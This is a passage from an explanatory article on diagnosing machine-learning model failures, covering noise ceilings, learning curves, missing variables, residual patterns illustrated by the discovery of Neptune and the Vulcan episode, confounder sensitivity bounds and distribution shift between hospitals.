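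Suppose the fractions company has two versions of its software, and the new one is better at predicting completed exercises. The company gives a fractions test to a random sample of pupils and finds that the old version classified 80% correctly and the new version 72%. If the sample has 1,000 pupils, this is good evidence that the company chose the wrong version by relying on the score, but with only 50 pupils, an 8-point gap could easily be chance. The company should also test some pupils whom the software rated very highly, because a random sample may include few of them and the score may be least reliable for them.

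In drug discovery, the equivalent would be to let each model choose untested molecules and then measure how well they bind. Li and colleagues ran a less direct but much cheaper test, comparing the original versions of several prediction programs with versions retrained on their reorganised data. For this they collected 115 complexes with exact affinities from records deposited after 2020. The original versions had done better on the reorganised test set because they had already trained on similar complexes, but the retrained versions generally did much better on the newer complexes.

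A sample of 115 complexes is enough to detect large differences but not small ones. If a model's correlation on such a sample is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.63. The sample is also not typical of drug discovery, because it includes only complexes whose structures are known from experiments. Chemists looking for a new drug rarely have that structure and must estimate it. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with computer-estimated positions for the ligands, and the retrained versions still did better.

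The direct measurement can itself be faulty, as with coding benchmarks whose tests reject correct programs, so researchers need to check some of its results by hand. It can also become a new target, for example if the fractions company uses the same 1,000 pupils to choose between hundreds of later versions. Asadi and colleagues recommend private benchmarks because public questions and answers can end up in training data. The company could still overuse a private fractions test, so it would need to test new pupils for important decisions.

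## Testing whether the inputs hold enough information

A model can also score badly on a sound metric because its inputs do not determine the answer. Before looking for a missing variable, researchers need to know how much of the error comes from mistakes in the labels, which no input can predict.

### Estimating the noise ceiling

Suppose each label is the true value plus a measurement error that is unrelated to it. A model that predicted every true value exactly would still have an expected squared error equal to the variance of the measurement errors. The null baseline's squared error is the variance of the observed labels. The highest R² a model can expect is therefore

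R² max = 1 − noise variance / observed variance

Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derived this formula and applied it to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. They wanted to predict the temperature at which an enzyme works best from its sequence of amino acids. Their dataset covered 5,343 enzymes, some with measurements from several experiments. Those repeated measurements implied that the errors had a standard deviation of 7.84 °C, while the observed temperatures had one of 16.32 °C. The ceiling was

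1 − 7.84² / 16.32² = 1 − 61.5 / 266.3 = 0.77

The best model that used only the sequence had an R² of 0.42, which is 0.58 short of a perfect score. Noise accounts for 0.23 of that gap. The remaining 0.35 has some other cause, which the ceiling does not show.

A ceiling applies only to the dataset it came from. Among enzymes whose best temperatures had a standard deviation of 10 °C, the same measurement errors would give a ceiling of 0.39.

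A model can predict a measurement more accurately than a repeat of the experiment does, because training on many cases averages out the errors in individual labels. Some models in Li and colleagues' simulations did so. An earlier method treated the repeat as the best possible prediction, but the repeat has errors of its own, so its expected squared distance from the first measurement is twice the noise variance. For the enzymes, this gives 1 − 2 × 61.5/266.3 = 0.54. A model that predicts as well as a repeat experiment may therefore still have room to improve.

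### Missing variables that look like noise

Repeated measurements can hide an omitted variable. Suppose many laboratories measure how well compounds dissolve, and each stirs its samples for its own fixed time, which affects the result. The labels have a variance of 16, of which 12 comes from real differences between compounds, 3 from stirring time and 1 from random error. Repeats within a laboratory share a stirring time, so they differ only by random error and give a ceiling of 1 − 1/16 = 0.94. Measurements of the same compound from different laboratories also vary with stirring time, which lowers the ceiling to 1 − 4/16 = 0.75.

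A model whose inputs carry no information about stirring time can score at most 0.75. Its developers may stop when it reaches that ceiling, although recording the stirring time could raise the score to as much as 0.94. The gain may be smaller, because some of the difference between the two ceilings may come from faults peculiar to one laboratory, such as a badly calibrated thermometer. Neither ceiling would reveal a condition that every laboratory kept the same.

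In solubility research, the choice of noise estimate has reversed a conclusion. Solubility is the greatest amount of a substance that will dissolve in a given liquid at a given temperature. Chemists express it on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference, and they have often cited 0.6 to 0.8 units as the disagreement between laboratories. In *DISSOLVR*, Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) took this range as the limit on accuracy. They reported that their model approached it and called results beyond it physically implausible, although they noted that repeated measurements within one laboratory typically vary less.

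In *SC3* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers and two new co-authors compared independent measurements of 481 solute-solvent combinations. The measurements differed by an average of 0.106 units. The best model's typical error on new solutes was about five times as large, so by this estimate the field was still far from the limit set by measurement noise.

The new figure is low partly because it leaves out sources that disagreed strongly with the others and averages absolute differences. Chemists usually report a model's error as a root mean square, which gives large errors more weight. With those sources included and a root mean square used instead, the disagreement is 0.356, still well below the old range. Several models in *SC3* also had typical errors under 0.5 on one test set, which would be hard to explain if the labels were as noisy as chemists had assumed.

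*SC3* also reports a possible sign of a missing variable. Some molecules come in two mirror-image forms, which in principle dissolve equally well in ordinary solvents. But measurements of the two forms of tryptophan, an amino acid, typically differed by 0.43 units, a factor of 2.7, in the same solvent at the same temperature. Ramani and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the samples had crystallised in different ways, which affects solubility. Laboratories may also have used different methods for the two forms, or someone may have mislabelled samples, and the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Crystal form and laboratory method would both be omitted variables, since the models receive only the solute, the solvent and the temperature.

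### Fitting a learning curve

A noise ceiling does not show whether more data would bring a model closer to it. To find out, researchers train the same model on samples of increasing size N and fit a curve to its root-mean-square error (RMSE) on a fixed test set:

RMSE(N) = a·N^(−b) + c

The term a·N^(−b) shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on b. The error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind is c. Enough data would eventually solve the problem if c is close to the noise in the labels, but if c is far above the noise, something other than the amount of data has to change.

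The *SC3* dataset holds 101,535 measurements of 1,327 solutes in 206 solvents. Ramani and colleagues trained 31 models on part of it, from classical formulas to a language model with three billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). LightGBM was the most accurate on solutes absent from the training data. It is a fairly simple method that combines many decision trees and takes standard chemical properties of each molecule as inputs. The language model had the lowest error on new combinations of solutes and familiar solvents but did clearly worse than LightGBM on new solutes.

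For the learning curves, they trained LightGBM and three sizes of a neural network called FastProp on seven samples, ranging from 5% to 100% of the 61,403 training measurements. The table gives the fitted value of c for each model on two of the test sets. The last row gives the root-mean-square noise, estimated from repeated measurements within each test set.

| Model | New combinations, familiar solvents | Solvents absent from training |
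|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.480 | 0.601 |
| FastProp, 0.3 million parameters | 0.438 | 0.659 |
| FastProp, 3 million parameters | 0.475 | 0.648 |
| FastProp, 9 million parameters | 0.468 | 0.696 |
| Noise | 0.147 | 0.034 |

For LightGBM on familiar solvents, the fit gives a = 588 and b = 1.02. With all the training data, the shrinking term is only about 0.008, and doubling the data would only halve it. That leaves an error of 0.480, little of which is noise. Independent errors add as squares, so noise accounts for 0.147²/0.480², or about 9%, of the squared error. The noise estimates are uncertain, particularly for unfamiliar solvents, where they are based on 83 sets of repeats. But every value of c in the table exceeds even the highest noise estimate, 0.356.

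Ramani and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in how the models represent molecules, not in the amount of data. They point out that the gap between training error and test error stopped changing as the samples grew, so overfitting is not the main cause. Making the neural network thirty times larger did not lower c, but changing the representation did affect accuracy. On new solutes, one tree-based method had a typical error of 0.593 with chemical properties as input and 0.766 with fingerprints. Models that used fingerprints treated hexane, an oily liquid, much like alcohols that share its long carbon chain but behave very differently as solvents.

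The evidence against a shortage of data is weaker than it looks, because the samples varied in the number of measurements but hardly in the number of molecules. The training set has an average of 54 measurements per solute, many of them at different temperatures in the same solvent. If the researchers drew measurements at random within each solvent, a solute with 54 measurements had about a 6% chance of being missing from the smallest sample (0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06). The larger samples therefore mostly added measurements of molecules that were already in the smallest one. The curves for new solutes were nearly flat, as one would expect if measuring a molecule at another temperature helps little in predicting other molecules. A training set with ten times as many solutes might have produced a different curve.

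Another of their experiments fits this reading. They trained FastProp first on about a million computed solvation energies, covering 11,029 solutes and 284 solvents, and then on the solubility data. With temperature fixed at 25 °C, the additional training reduced the error on unfamiliar solvents from 0.684 to 0.570, a 31% reduction in squared error. The model's inputs were the same with and without this training, so a missing variable cannot have caused that part of the error. The benefit was much smaller when temperature varied, and at 25 °C there was no benefit on new solutes when the model was trained on all the solubility data.

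### Why a high floor has more than one explanation

c includes both the irreducible error for the given inputs and any learning error that would remain even with unlimited data. Fitting a curve to the total error cannot separate the two.

The baker's two possible problems show why. Without the market calendar, his best model predicts 230 loaves for every dry Saturday, and its error levels off at √1,000, or about 32 loaves, while chance alone would give an error of 10. Suppose instead that the market comes every second Saturday and he has recorded all the dates, but his model can only fit a straight line through them. A straight line can't go up and down every other week, so this model also predicts 230 and its error levels off at 32. The two learning curves are the same, although fixing the first model requires the calendar and fixing the second requires a better way of using the dates.

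In the solubility data, crystal form could have the same role as the calendar. Ramani and colleagues did not test this, and they say they cannot recommend a particular architecture or encoding to fix the representation. A representation that lowers c with the same three inputs would show that part of the floor was learning error. Failure to find one would be harder to interpret, because an untried representation might still lower c.

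### Adding a candidate variable

If researchers suspect that a particular variable is missing, they can record it, add it to the inputs and compare the retrained model with one trained on a shuffled copy of the variable. The shuffled copy serves as a control because adding any input, even a useless one, can change a model's score a little through chance or its effect on training. If the baker's error falls by 2 loaves with shuffled market days and by 22 with the real ones, the information in the calendar accounts for about 20 loaves of the reduction.

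The result of one shuffle may be luck, so researchers usually repeat the procedure. If the real variable scores better than each of 99 shuffled copies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100.

Li and colleagues added a candidate variable to their enzyme data, the temperature at which the organism that makes each enzyme grows best. This raised the best R² from 0.42 to 0.56, compared with a ceiling of 0.79. But they knew the growth temperature for only 2,917 of the 5,343 enzymes, so the two scores come from different samples, which may explain part of the gain. By contrast, using more information from the sequence itself didn't help, as 5,494 features calculated from the sequence predicted no better than the proportions of the 20 amino acids.

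They also removed measurements that seemed unlikely to be an enzyme's true best temperature. This improved the scores only of models that received the growth temperature. Similarly, in their simulations with ten relevant inputs, removing the noisiest labels helped models that received eight or all ten inputs but not models that received only two. If cleaning the labels makes no difference to a poor model, incomplete inputs are one possible reason.

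Even when the test succeeds, the old inputs may already have contained the information. A sequence usually resembles those of related organisms, so it may contain clues to the growth temperature that the model could not extract from a few thousand examples. Similarly, the weekday would help a baker who had recorded only the number of days since the shop opened, even though that number determines the weekday. To check, researchers can try to predict the new variable from the old inputs. If they can do so accurately, the new variable has mostly improved how existing information is represented; otherwise, it has probably added information.

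Randomly chosen inputs can also serve as a control. *Crowdsourced assessment of common genetic contribution to predicting anti-TNF treatment response* describes a contest to predict which patients with rheumatoid arthritis would not respond to a widely used type of drug. In its second phase, teams submitted predictions based on clinical data alone, predictions that also used genetic markers they had chosen, and 100 sets of predictions that used the same number of markers drawn at random. People with shared ancestry tend to have similar markers, so even random markers carry some information about a patient's background. Shuffling would destroy that information, which makes random markers a stricter control in this respect. If the chosen markers beat shuffled markers but not random ones, the gain may have come from ancestry in general.

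### The Fragile Families Challenge

In the Fragile Families Challenge, the inputs covered most of what experts thought relevant. The survey's staff had interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and had visited homes to test the children's vocabulary and measure their height and weight. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data. The organisers withheld genetic and geographic information to protect privacy.

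The 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. The teams received the outcomes for half of the 4,242 families, and the organisers used the other half for scoring. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four.

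The organisers also built a simple benchmark with only four inputs. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. An ordinary regression on these inputs did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others.

The comparison resembles an added-variable test with nearly 13,000 variables at once, and they added little. The other variables may contain almost no further information about these outcomes, or there may have been too few training cases for any method to find the information they do contain.

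When an outcome is rare, a low R² can also make a prediction look less useful than it is. In the training data, about 6% of families had experienced an eviction, compared with 21% for lay-offs and 23% for job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that such differences in prevalence make R² hard to compare across the outcomes. Suppose a model identifies a tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 24%, while the rest have a risk of 4%, giving an overall rate of 6%. Predicting these two risks perfectly gives an R² of only 0.06, yet the first group's risk is six times the second's, which might matter a great deal to a housing charity.

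Salganik and colleagues also found that, although the teams used many different methods, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Combining the submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. For each outcome, the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. All the teams made accurate predictions for many children and bad ones for a few.

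Any group of weak models would produce this pattern, so it does not show that the data lacked something about particular families. The hardest children to predict were those with unusually high or low grades. Suppose one model predicts a grade average of 2.7 for every child and another predicts 2.9. For a child who gets 2.8, both have a squared error of 0.01. For a child who gets 1.25, the errors are 2.1 and 2.7. The error depends much more on the child than on the model, although neither model uses any information about the child. The teams had also trained on the same few thousand families, so they may have shared the same learning error. The organisers' finding does make it unlikely that one team's poor choice of method was to blame. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) takes the results as evidence of structural constraints on predicting life courses, which is a stronger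 conclusion than they support.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, similarly said in VentureBeat's *AI is bad at predicting GPA, grit, eviction, job training, layoffs* that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories are "missing some important variable". She thought it was too early to know which.

### What 40 families said

In the follow-up study, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for missing variables through 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose mainly children whose grades were much better or worse than the Challenge's most accurate model had predicted, plus some whose grades it had predicted well. None of the children had been in the training data. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, to avoid steering the conversation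 towards an explanation. A colleague who did know them asked follow-up questions at the end.

Lundberg and colleagues sort the missing information into three kinds. The first is events after the surveys at age 9. Bella had a happy childhood with married parents in steady work, but her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella's grades fell, and she eventually left school. Charles's term in the basement was a smaller event of the same kind.

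The second kind is information that the surveys could have collected by age 9 but did not. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that allowed her to attend a better school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04, but she reported 3.75.

The third kind is information that the surveys collected too crudely. When asked at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In her interview she described physical fights with her mother, who sometimes threw her out or called the police. In the data she looked the same as any child with a somewhat distant mother. Her predicted average was 2.71, and her actual average was 1.25.

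These accounts are good sources of candidate variables but weak evidence about causes. People look for reasons when they explain how a life turned out, and other children lose a parent without leaving school. Accounts from 40 families also can't show how much of the total error comes from each kind of missing information. To measure that, researchers would have to survey thousands of families about, say, the neighbours and relatives who help with a child, then compare the prediction error when a model uses the real answers with the error when it uses shuffled ones.

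Even then, the new answers might not help. The interviews produced many details that each mattered to only one child, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a boy who loved fitness. Recording all such details would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of children. Lundberg and colleagues suppose that an expert narrowed the survey down to 1,000 features and said that only single features and pairs of them matter. A linear model would still have to estimate 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children.

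They therefore expect that life outcomes will usually be hard to predict from long-running surveys, except over very short periods or where an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. They present this as speculation that other studies should test.

### The reply from Yan and Rahal

In a March 2025 reply in *Nature Computational Science*, Yan and Rahal object to drawing general conclusions about predictability from such results, because irreducible error always depends on the available inputs.

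Yan and Rahal propose dividing the error into four parts instead of two. The first comes from missing or badly measured inputs, the second from a badly measured outcome, the third from the model, and the fourth from chance. Only the fourth is irreducible. Hennessey's answer about her mother belongs to the first part. The second part matters here because all six outcomes were self-reported, and a child who misremembers a grade adds error that no question about the family could remove. Yan and Rahal also note that chance affects some outcomes more than others; for example, it is harder to predict when someone will have a child than whether they will.

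Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to a fixed set of features and say that researchers can reduce it by changing the task, so they differ from Yan and Rahal mainly in what they expect from better data. Yan and Rahal write that studies using administrative records and children's essays are beginning to achieve high accuracy, but they cite, among others, the Danish study, whose predictions of death were right only about 78% of the time. Their main point does not depend on that study. No number of failed attempts can prove that an outcome is unpredictable, because nobody can list every variable that might matter.

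For the same reason, their argument can't show that any particular outcome will become predictable. It also doesn't establish when the information would be available. A survey at age 14 could have recorded the death of Bella's father, and a model with that input might have predicted her grades well. But a school deciding which nine-year-olds to help could not have used that model.

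## Inferring an unseen variable from the errors it leaves

Researchers can add a variable to a model only after they have thought of it. Lundberg and colleagues looked for candidates by interviewing families, but researchers can also find some by examining a model's errors. A pattern in the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the predictions, may indicate what kind of variable is missing and where to look for it.

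### Patterns in the residuals

Among cases with the same inputs, the residuals of the best possible predictor average zero. If a model's residuals vary systematically with one of its inputs, the model has not found that predictor, and at least part of its error is learning error. If they vary with something the model does not receive, such as the date, the laboratory or the batch of samples, a variable connected with it may be missing. But a poorly trained model can produce the same pattern if, say, one laboratory handles most of the cases that the model fits badly. A badly calibrated instrument in that laboratory would also produce it, in which case the error is in the labels.

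Without the market calendar, the baker's forecast for a dry Saturday is typically 30 loaves too high or too low. Residuals that cluster around −30 and +30, with few near zero, suggest that he is missing a variable with two values. If the market runs only from April to September, the positive residuals will all fall in those months, and he can ask what happens in the town then. If the market comes at random, the dates won't help him, and the two clusters will be his only evidence of the missing variable.

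Such patterns are best sought in held-out cases, because a flexible model can fit its training cases so closely that the residuals there are almost zero, even when a variable is missing. The search needs two sets of held-out cases, one to find a pattern and another to confirm it. The baker's residuals have a standard deviation of about 32 loaves, so the average residual of any 25 Saturdays has a standard error of about 32/√25 = 6.4. An average of 13 loaves or more in either direction would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. But if he tries 40 unrelated groupings, such as by staff rota or phase of the moon, he can expect about two to pass by chance. The market months, with an average of +30, should stand out again on new Saturdays, while a grouping that passed by chance probably won't.

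A more systematic check is to train a second model on half of the held-out cases to predict the residuals from dates, places, batches and subgroups, then score it on the other half. If it reliably beats a null baseline, the residuals have structure. The two halves should not share a batch or a season. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for most of one winter, so splitting alternate weeks of that winter between the halves would have revealed a pattern that might not recur the next year.

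### Uranus and the discovery of Neptune

Nineteenth-century astronomers reasoned from residuals in much the same way, using a physical law instead of a trained model. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables that used Newton's law of gravitation to predict the future positions of Uranus, and the planet soon departed from them. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier on the explanations proposed at the time, which included resistance from the ether (a substance that supposedly filled space), a large moon, an unknown planet, and a law of gravitation that did not hold exactly so far from the Sun. According to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014), Friedrich Bessel suggested in the 1820s that gravity varies from one body to another, but experiments contradicted this and astronomers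 had dropped the idea by the 1840s.

Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams separately assumed that Newton's law was right and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. Adams guessed the planet's orbit, calculated the path Uranus would then follow, and adjusted the guess to bring that path closer to the observations. This is essentially how a developer fits a model, except that Adams was fitting the properties of an input nobody had observed. Johann Galle in Berlin received Le Verrier's predicted position by letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within 1° of that position and about 10° from the one Adams had predicted earlier.

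The residuals in Uranus's orbit did not fully determine Neptune's. Adams and Le Verrier both greatly overestimated Neptune's distance from the Sun, partly because they relied on a rule of thumb about planetary spacing. Their calculated orbits were close to the real one mainly during the years covered by the observations of Uranus. A variable inferred from a model's residuals may likewise fit the cases at hand and fail on others.

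Neptune was also already in the records. Observers in Paris had noted it as a star on 8 and 10 May 1795. The planet had moved between the two dates, but the difference in position looked like an observation error.

### Mercury and the planet that did not exist

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. As seen from Earth, it advances by 5,599.7 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Berche and Medina attribute 5,025.6 of these to the slow turning of Earth's axis and 531.5 to the pull of the other planets, mainly Venus, Jupiter and Earth. That leaves 42.6 arcseconds unexplained, with an uncertainty of about 0.9.

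In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another planet, or a group of asteroids, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. That December a French doctor and amateur astronomer wrote to him that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan and calculated its orbit. Vulcan did not appear on the dates he predicted, and he kept revising the orbit as further reports arrived. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) points out that some astronomers had "observed" Vulcan before the field gave it up. In 1908, after photographing three eclipses, astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California declared the search over.

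Other astronomers kept to the known planets and changed the law of gravity. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the exponent is 2. Hall showed in the 1890s that an exponent of 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's extra advance, but it gave wrong predictions for other planets. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, gives an extra advance of 43.0 arcseconds, well within the uncertainty, with no exponent or hidden mass to adjust.

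Relativity uses the same inputs Le Verrier had, the Sun and the known planets, and changes only the form of the law. In machine-learning terms, the 43 arcseconds were learning error, which Le Verrier mistook for the effect of a missing input.

Le Verrier could hardly have known this from Mercury's residuals alone, since a suitable planet would have produced the same advance. The explanations differed in what they implied elsewhere. Neptune had to be at a particular place on a particular night, which astronomers could check with a telescope without referring to Uranus. Vulcan was testable too, since it had to cross the Sun on certain dates and be visible during eclipses, but astronomers could blame each failed search on the Sun's glare, and each revised orbit delayed a conclusion.

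A developer can test the form of a model more easily, by training a very different architecture on the same inputs. If the pattern in the residuals disappears, no input was missing. If it remains, a missing variable becomes more likely, but the models may still share a wrong assumption. For decades, astronomers calculated Mercury's orbit with the same law, so their agreement about the leftover advance was not evidence for Vulcan.

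Residuals can also have causes other than a missing body or a wrong law. *Gravitational Anomalies in the Solar System?* (2014) describes how, in the late 1980s, astronomers used small unexplained residuals in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of another distant planet. The residuals were about as large as the known systematic errors in the observations, and the calculations included Neptune but with an inaccurate mass. *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) adds the case of the Moon, whose orbit slowly changes because of the tides it raises on Earth.

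### How large a missing variable must be

Even before anyone measures a candidate variable, simple arithmetic limits what it could do. Suppose a model has an R² of 0.40 and someone claims that one missing variable would raise it to 0.80. The model leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, and the variable would have to account for 40 of those 60 points:

(0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.67

The unseen variable must therefore explain two-thirds of the remaining variance, which means a correlation of about 0.82 with the best model's residuals. Service quality did this in the restaurant example, but few single variables explain that much. If label noise limits R² to 0.90, the variable must explain 40 of the 50 percentage points that remain explainable, or 80%.

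Rare events are harder to infer from errors because they usually add little to the average error. Suppose an event is unrelated to the other inputs, happens in a fraction p of cases and changes the outcome by an amount D. Leaving it out adds p(1 − p)D² to the expected squared error. The market takes place on half of the Saturdays and sells 60 extra loaves, so leaving it out adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 60² = 900. If the market came on only one Saturday in 20, it would have to sell about 138 extra loaves to add the same error. Similarly, an unusual event in one child's life can greatly change that child's grades and still explain almost none of the error across thousands of children.

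### Bounding the bias in a causal estimate

A different calculation applies when researchers want to know the effect of one variable on another. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, asked how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to overturn an estimate from a linear regression. Let D be the supposed cause, Y the outcome and Z the confounder. Let R²(D) be the share of the variance in D that Z explains, after accounting for the recorded variables. Let R²(Y) be the share of the variance in Y that Z explains, after accounting for D as well. The size of the bias is then

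|bias| = √[R²(Y) × R²(D) / (1 − R²(D))] × sd(Y) / sd(D)

where sd(Y) and sd(D) are the standard deviations of what is left of Y and D before adding Z. With several confounders, the formula gives the largest possible bias.

The fertiliser example can be used to check the formula. In the home region, soil quality explains 25% of the variance in fertiliser use and 75% of the variance in yield that fertiliser leaves unexplained. The square root is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 0.75) = 0.5. Multiplying it by the ratio of the standard deviations, 2/1, gives a bias of 1, which matches the difference between the model's learned slope of 2 and the true effect of 1.

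Since nobody knows these shares for an unmeasured confounder, Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the problem in a robustness value. This is the share that a confounder would have to explain of both D and Y to reduce the estimate to zero. If D explains a share R² of the variance in Y that the recorded variables leave unexplained, and f² = R²/(1 − R²), then

RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Their main example is a survey about the violence in Darfur. People whom the violence had directly harmed scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, after adjusting for village, age, sex and other characteristics. The tutorial *sensitivity analysis* reports an R² of 2.2% and a robustness value of 13.9%. A confounder that explained 13.9% of the remaining variance in both harm and attitudes could therefore account for the whole estimate, but one that explained less of both could not. A confounder that explained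 7.6% of both would be enough for the estimate to lose statistical significance at the 5% level.

A confounder that explains less of harm has to explain more of attitudes to have the same effect, and vice versa. One that explained 5% of harm and 20% of attitudes would cut the estimate from 0.097 to about 0.03. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) also describes an extreme scenario in which the confounder explains all the remaining variance in the outcome. In the Darfur survey, such a confounder would need to explain only 2.2% of harm.

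Whether 13.9% is reassuring depends on which confounders are plausible. *Long Story Short* (2021), which extends these bounds to machine-learning methods, reports robustness values of only about 1% to 2% for an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. Variation in people's true income that the data missed could plausibly overturn that estimate. Researchers often compare a hypothetical confounder with a recorded variable, asking, for instance, whether it could be three times as strong as sex. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that this comparison can be defined in many ways, each leading to a different check, and that data alone cannot refute even the assumption of no bias. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), someone usually still has to judge how large a bias is plausible.

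These results concern coefficients, not prediction error. Adding the market calendar would remove nine-tenths of the baker's squared error, even though leaving it out does not bias the estimated price effect. A robustness value does not measure how well a model predicts. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of similar form without assuming a linear model, but that bound applies to the correlation between two sets of residuals, which also does not measure prediction error.

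### When "something is missing" is testable

One fair objection is that a missing variable could explain any failure. If we define Z as a model's residuals, adding Z to the inputs would make every prediction perfect, but Z is only a list of the model's mistakes. The bare claim that some variable would remove the error is therefore true whatever the results.

Philosophers have argued over Neptune for the same reason. As Lahav and Massimi recount, Karl Popper described the proposal of a new planet as an attempt to protect Newton's theory from refutation. Imre Lakatos replied that scientists rarely abandon a successful theory over one bad result, and that an added assumption should be judged by whether it leads to new predictions that come true. On this view, Le Verrier was entitled to propose both Neptune and Vulcan, but observations confirmed only Neptune.

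The claim that a missing variable is causing a machine learning failure becomes testable when its supporters name the variable, predict how much of the error it will remove, and measure it without using the residuals. The baker can predict that a market calendar will remove about 900 of his 1,000 units of squared error. If he gets the calendar from the town hall and the error falls by only 50, he should look for another cause. The measurement has to be reliable, because a poor measurement can hide a real variable or, as with the sightings of Vulcan, support one that doesn't exist.

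Sometimes nobody can make the measurement yet. Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, in 1930 to explain a form of radioactive decay, and physicists did not detect it until 1956. Astronomers still face a choice between explaining the motions of galaxies with unseen matter, called dark matter, and explaining them with a new law of gravity. *Dark Matter* (2024) reports that no convincing change to the law of gravity reproduces all the anomalies, which supports dark matter, but less strongly than detecting it directly would. A long wait for detection does not refute a hypothesis, but it is a reason not to treat the hypothesis as established.

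McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues more broadly that in scientific discovery with machine learning, many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same observations, and a larger sample of the same kind cannot determine which is right. In the nineteenth century, for example, foul air predicted outbreaks of disease, and cleaning up cities often improved health. This evidence fitted the theory that bad air caused disease, but it also fitted the germ theory, because sewage both smells and carries germs. Doctors needed new kinds of evidence to tell the two theories apart, such as comparisons between households with different water supplies.

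His worked example uses Gregor Mendel's peas, which are round or wrinkled and yellow or green. In the second generation after a cross, the four combinations appear in a ratio of 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and gives each pea a 3/4 chance of being round and a 3/4 chance of being yellow. Crossing the first-generation plants with wrinkled green ones separates the two explanations, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rule still predicts 9:3:3:1. Counting more peas from the original cross can never do this.

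McCormick also trained 60 neural networks on simulated peas from the original cross and 60 on several crosses with labels, then used them all to predict the offspring of a round yellow and a wrinkled green plant. Among the networks with nearly the best test scores, a measure of disagreement was 0.095 for those trained on the original cross and 0.029 for those trained on several. This is modest evidence, since the additional data included the cross being predicted, and networks can all give the same wrong answer. The argument follows from the logic of the pea counts and does not need the simulation.

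He proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should name at least one result that would rule it out, from a new setting, an intervention or a new measurement. The same standard should apply to people who blame a failure on the metric, because that is just as easy to do without evidence. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best R² for grades was 0.19. Someone who thinks that including support from neighbours and relatives as a predictor would raise it to 0.30 is claiming that this support explains about 14% of the remaining variance. If a large survey measured the support well and found that it explained only 1% of that variance, the claim would be wrong, although some other variable could still be missing.

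## Testing across hospitals, laboratories and datasets

Researchers can often rule out an explanation for a model's failure by training the model on data from one hospital, laboratory or region, testing it on data from another, and asking why it does worse there.

The drop can come from an input shift or a relation shift, which many papers call covariate shift and concept shift. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, and does well on young patients but badly on old ones. If the new hospital has more old patients, the developers can give old patients more weight in training or collect more of their records. But if patients with identical records return more often at the new hospital, reweighting the original data will not help, because patients with those records had different outcomes at the first hospital. An unrecorded variable may be responsible,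 such as whether patients have someone at home to look after them. The hospitals may also measure blood pressure or define a return differently, or doctors at the new hospital may discharge people sooner.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, present a method called DISDE that estimates how much each kind of shift contributes. Two settings can be compared only on inputs that occur in both. If the home hospital has no patients over 80, its records cannot show how such patients would have fared there. DISDE therefore uses a shared distribution, a mix of inputs that gives most weight to cases common in both settings. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x at home and in the new setting, the shared frequency is proportional to

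p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small whenever either frequency is small. Let R_home(x) and R_new(x) be the model's average error on cases with input x in each setting. The increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

- Input shift, home to shared: the average of R_home over the shared mix, minus its average over the home mix.
- Relation shift: the average of R_new minus R_home, both over the shared mix.
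- Input shift, shared to new: the average of R_new over the new mix, minus its average over the shared mix.

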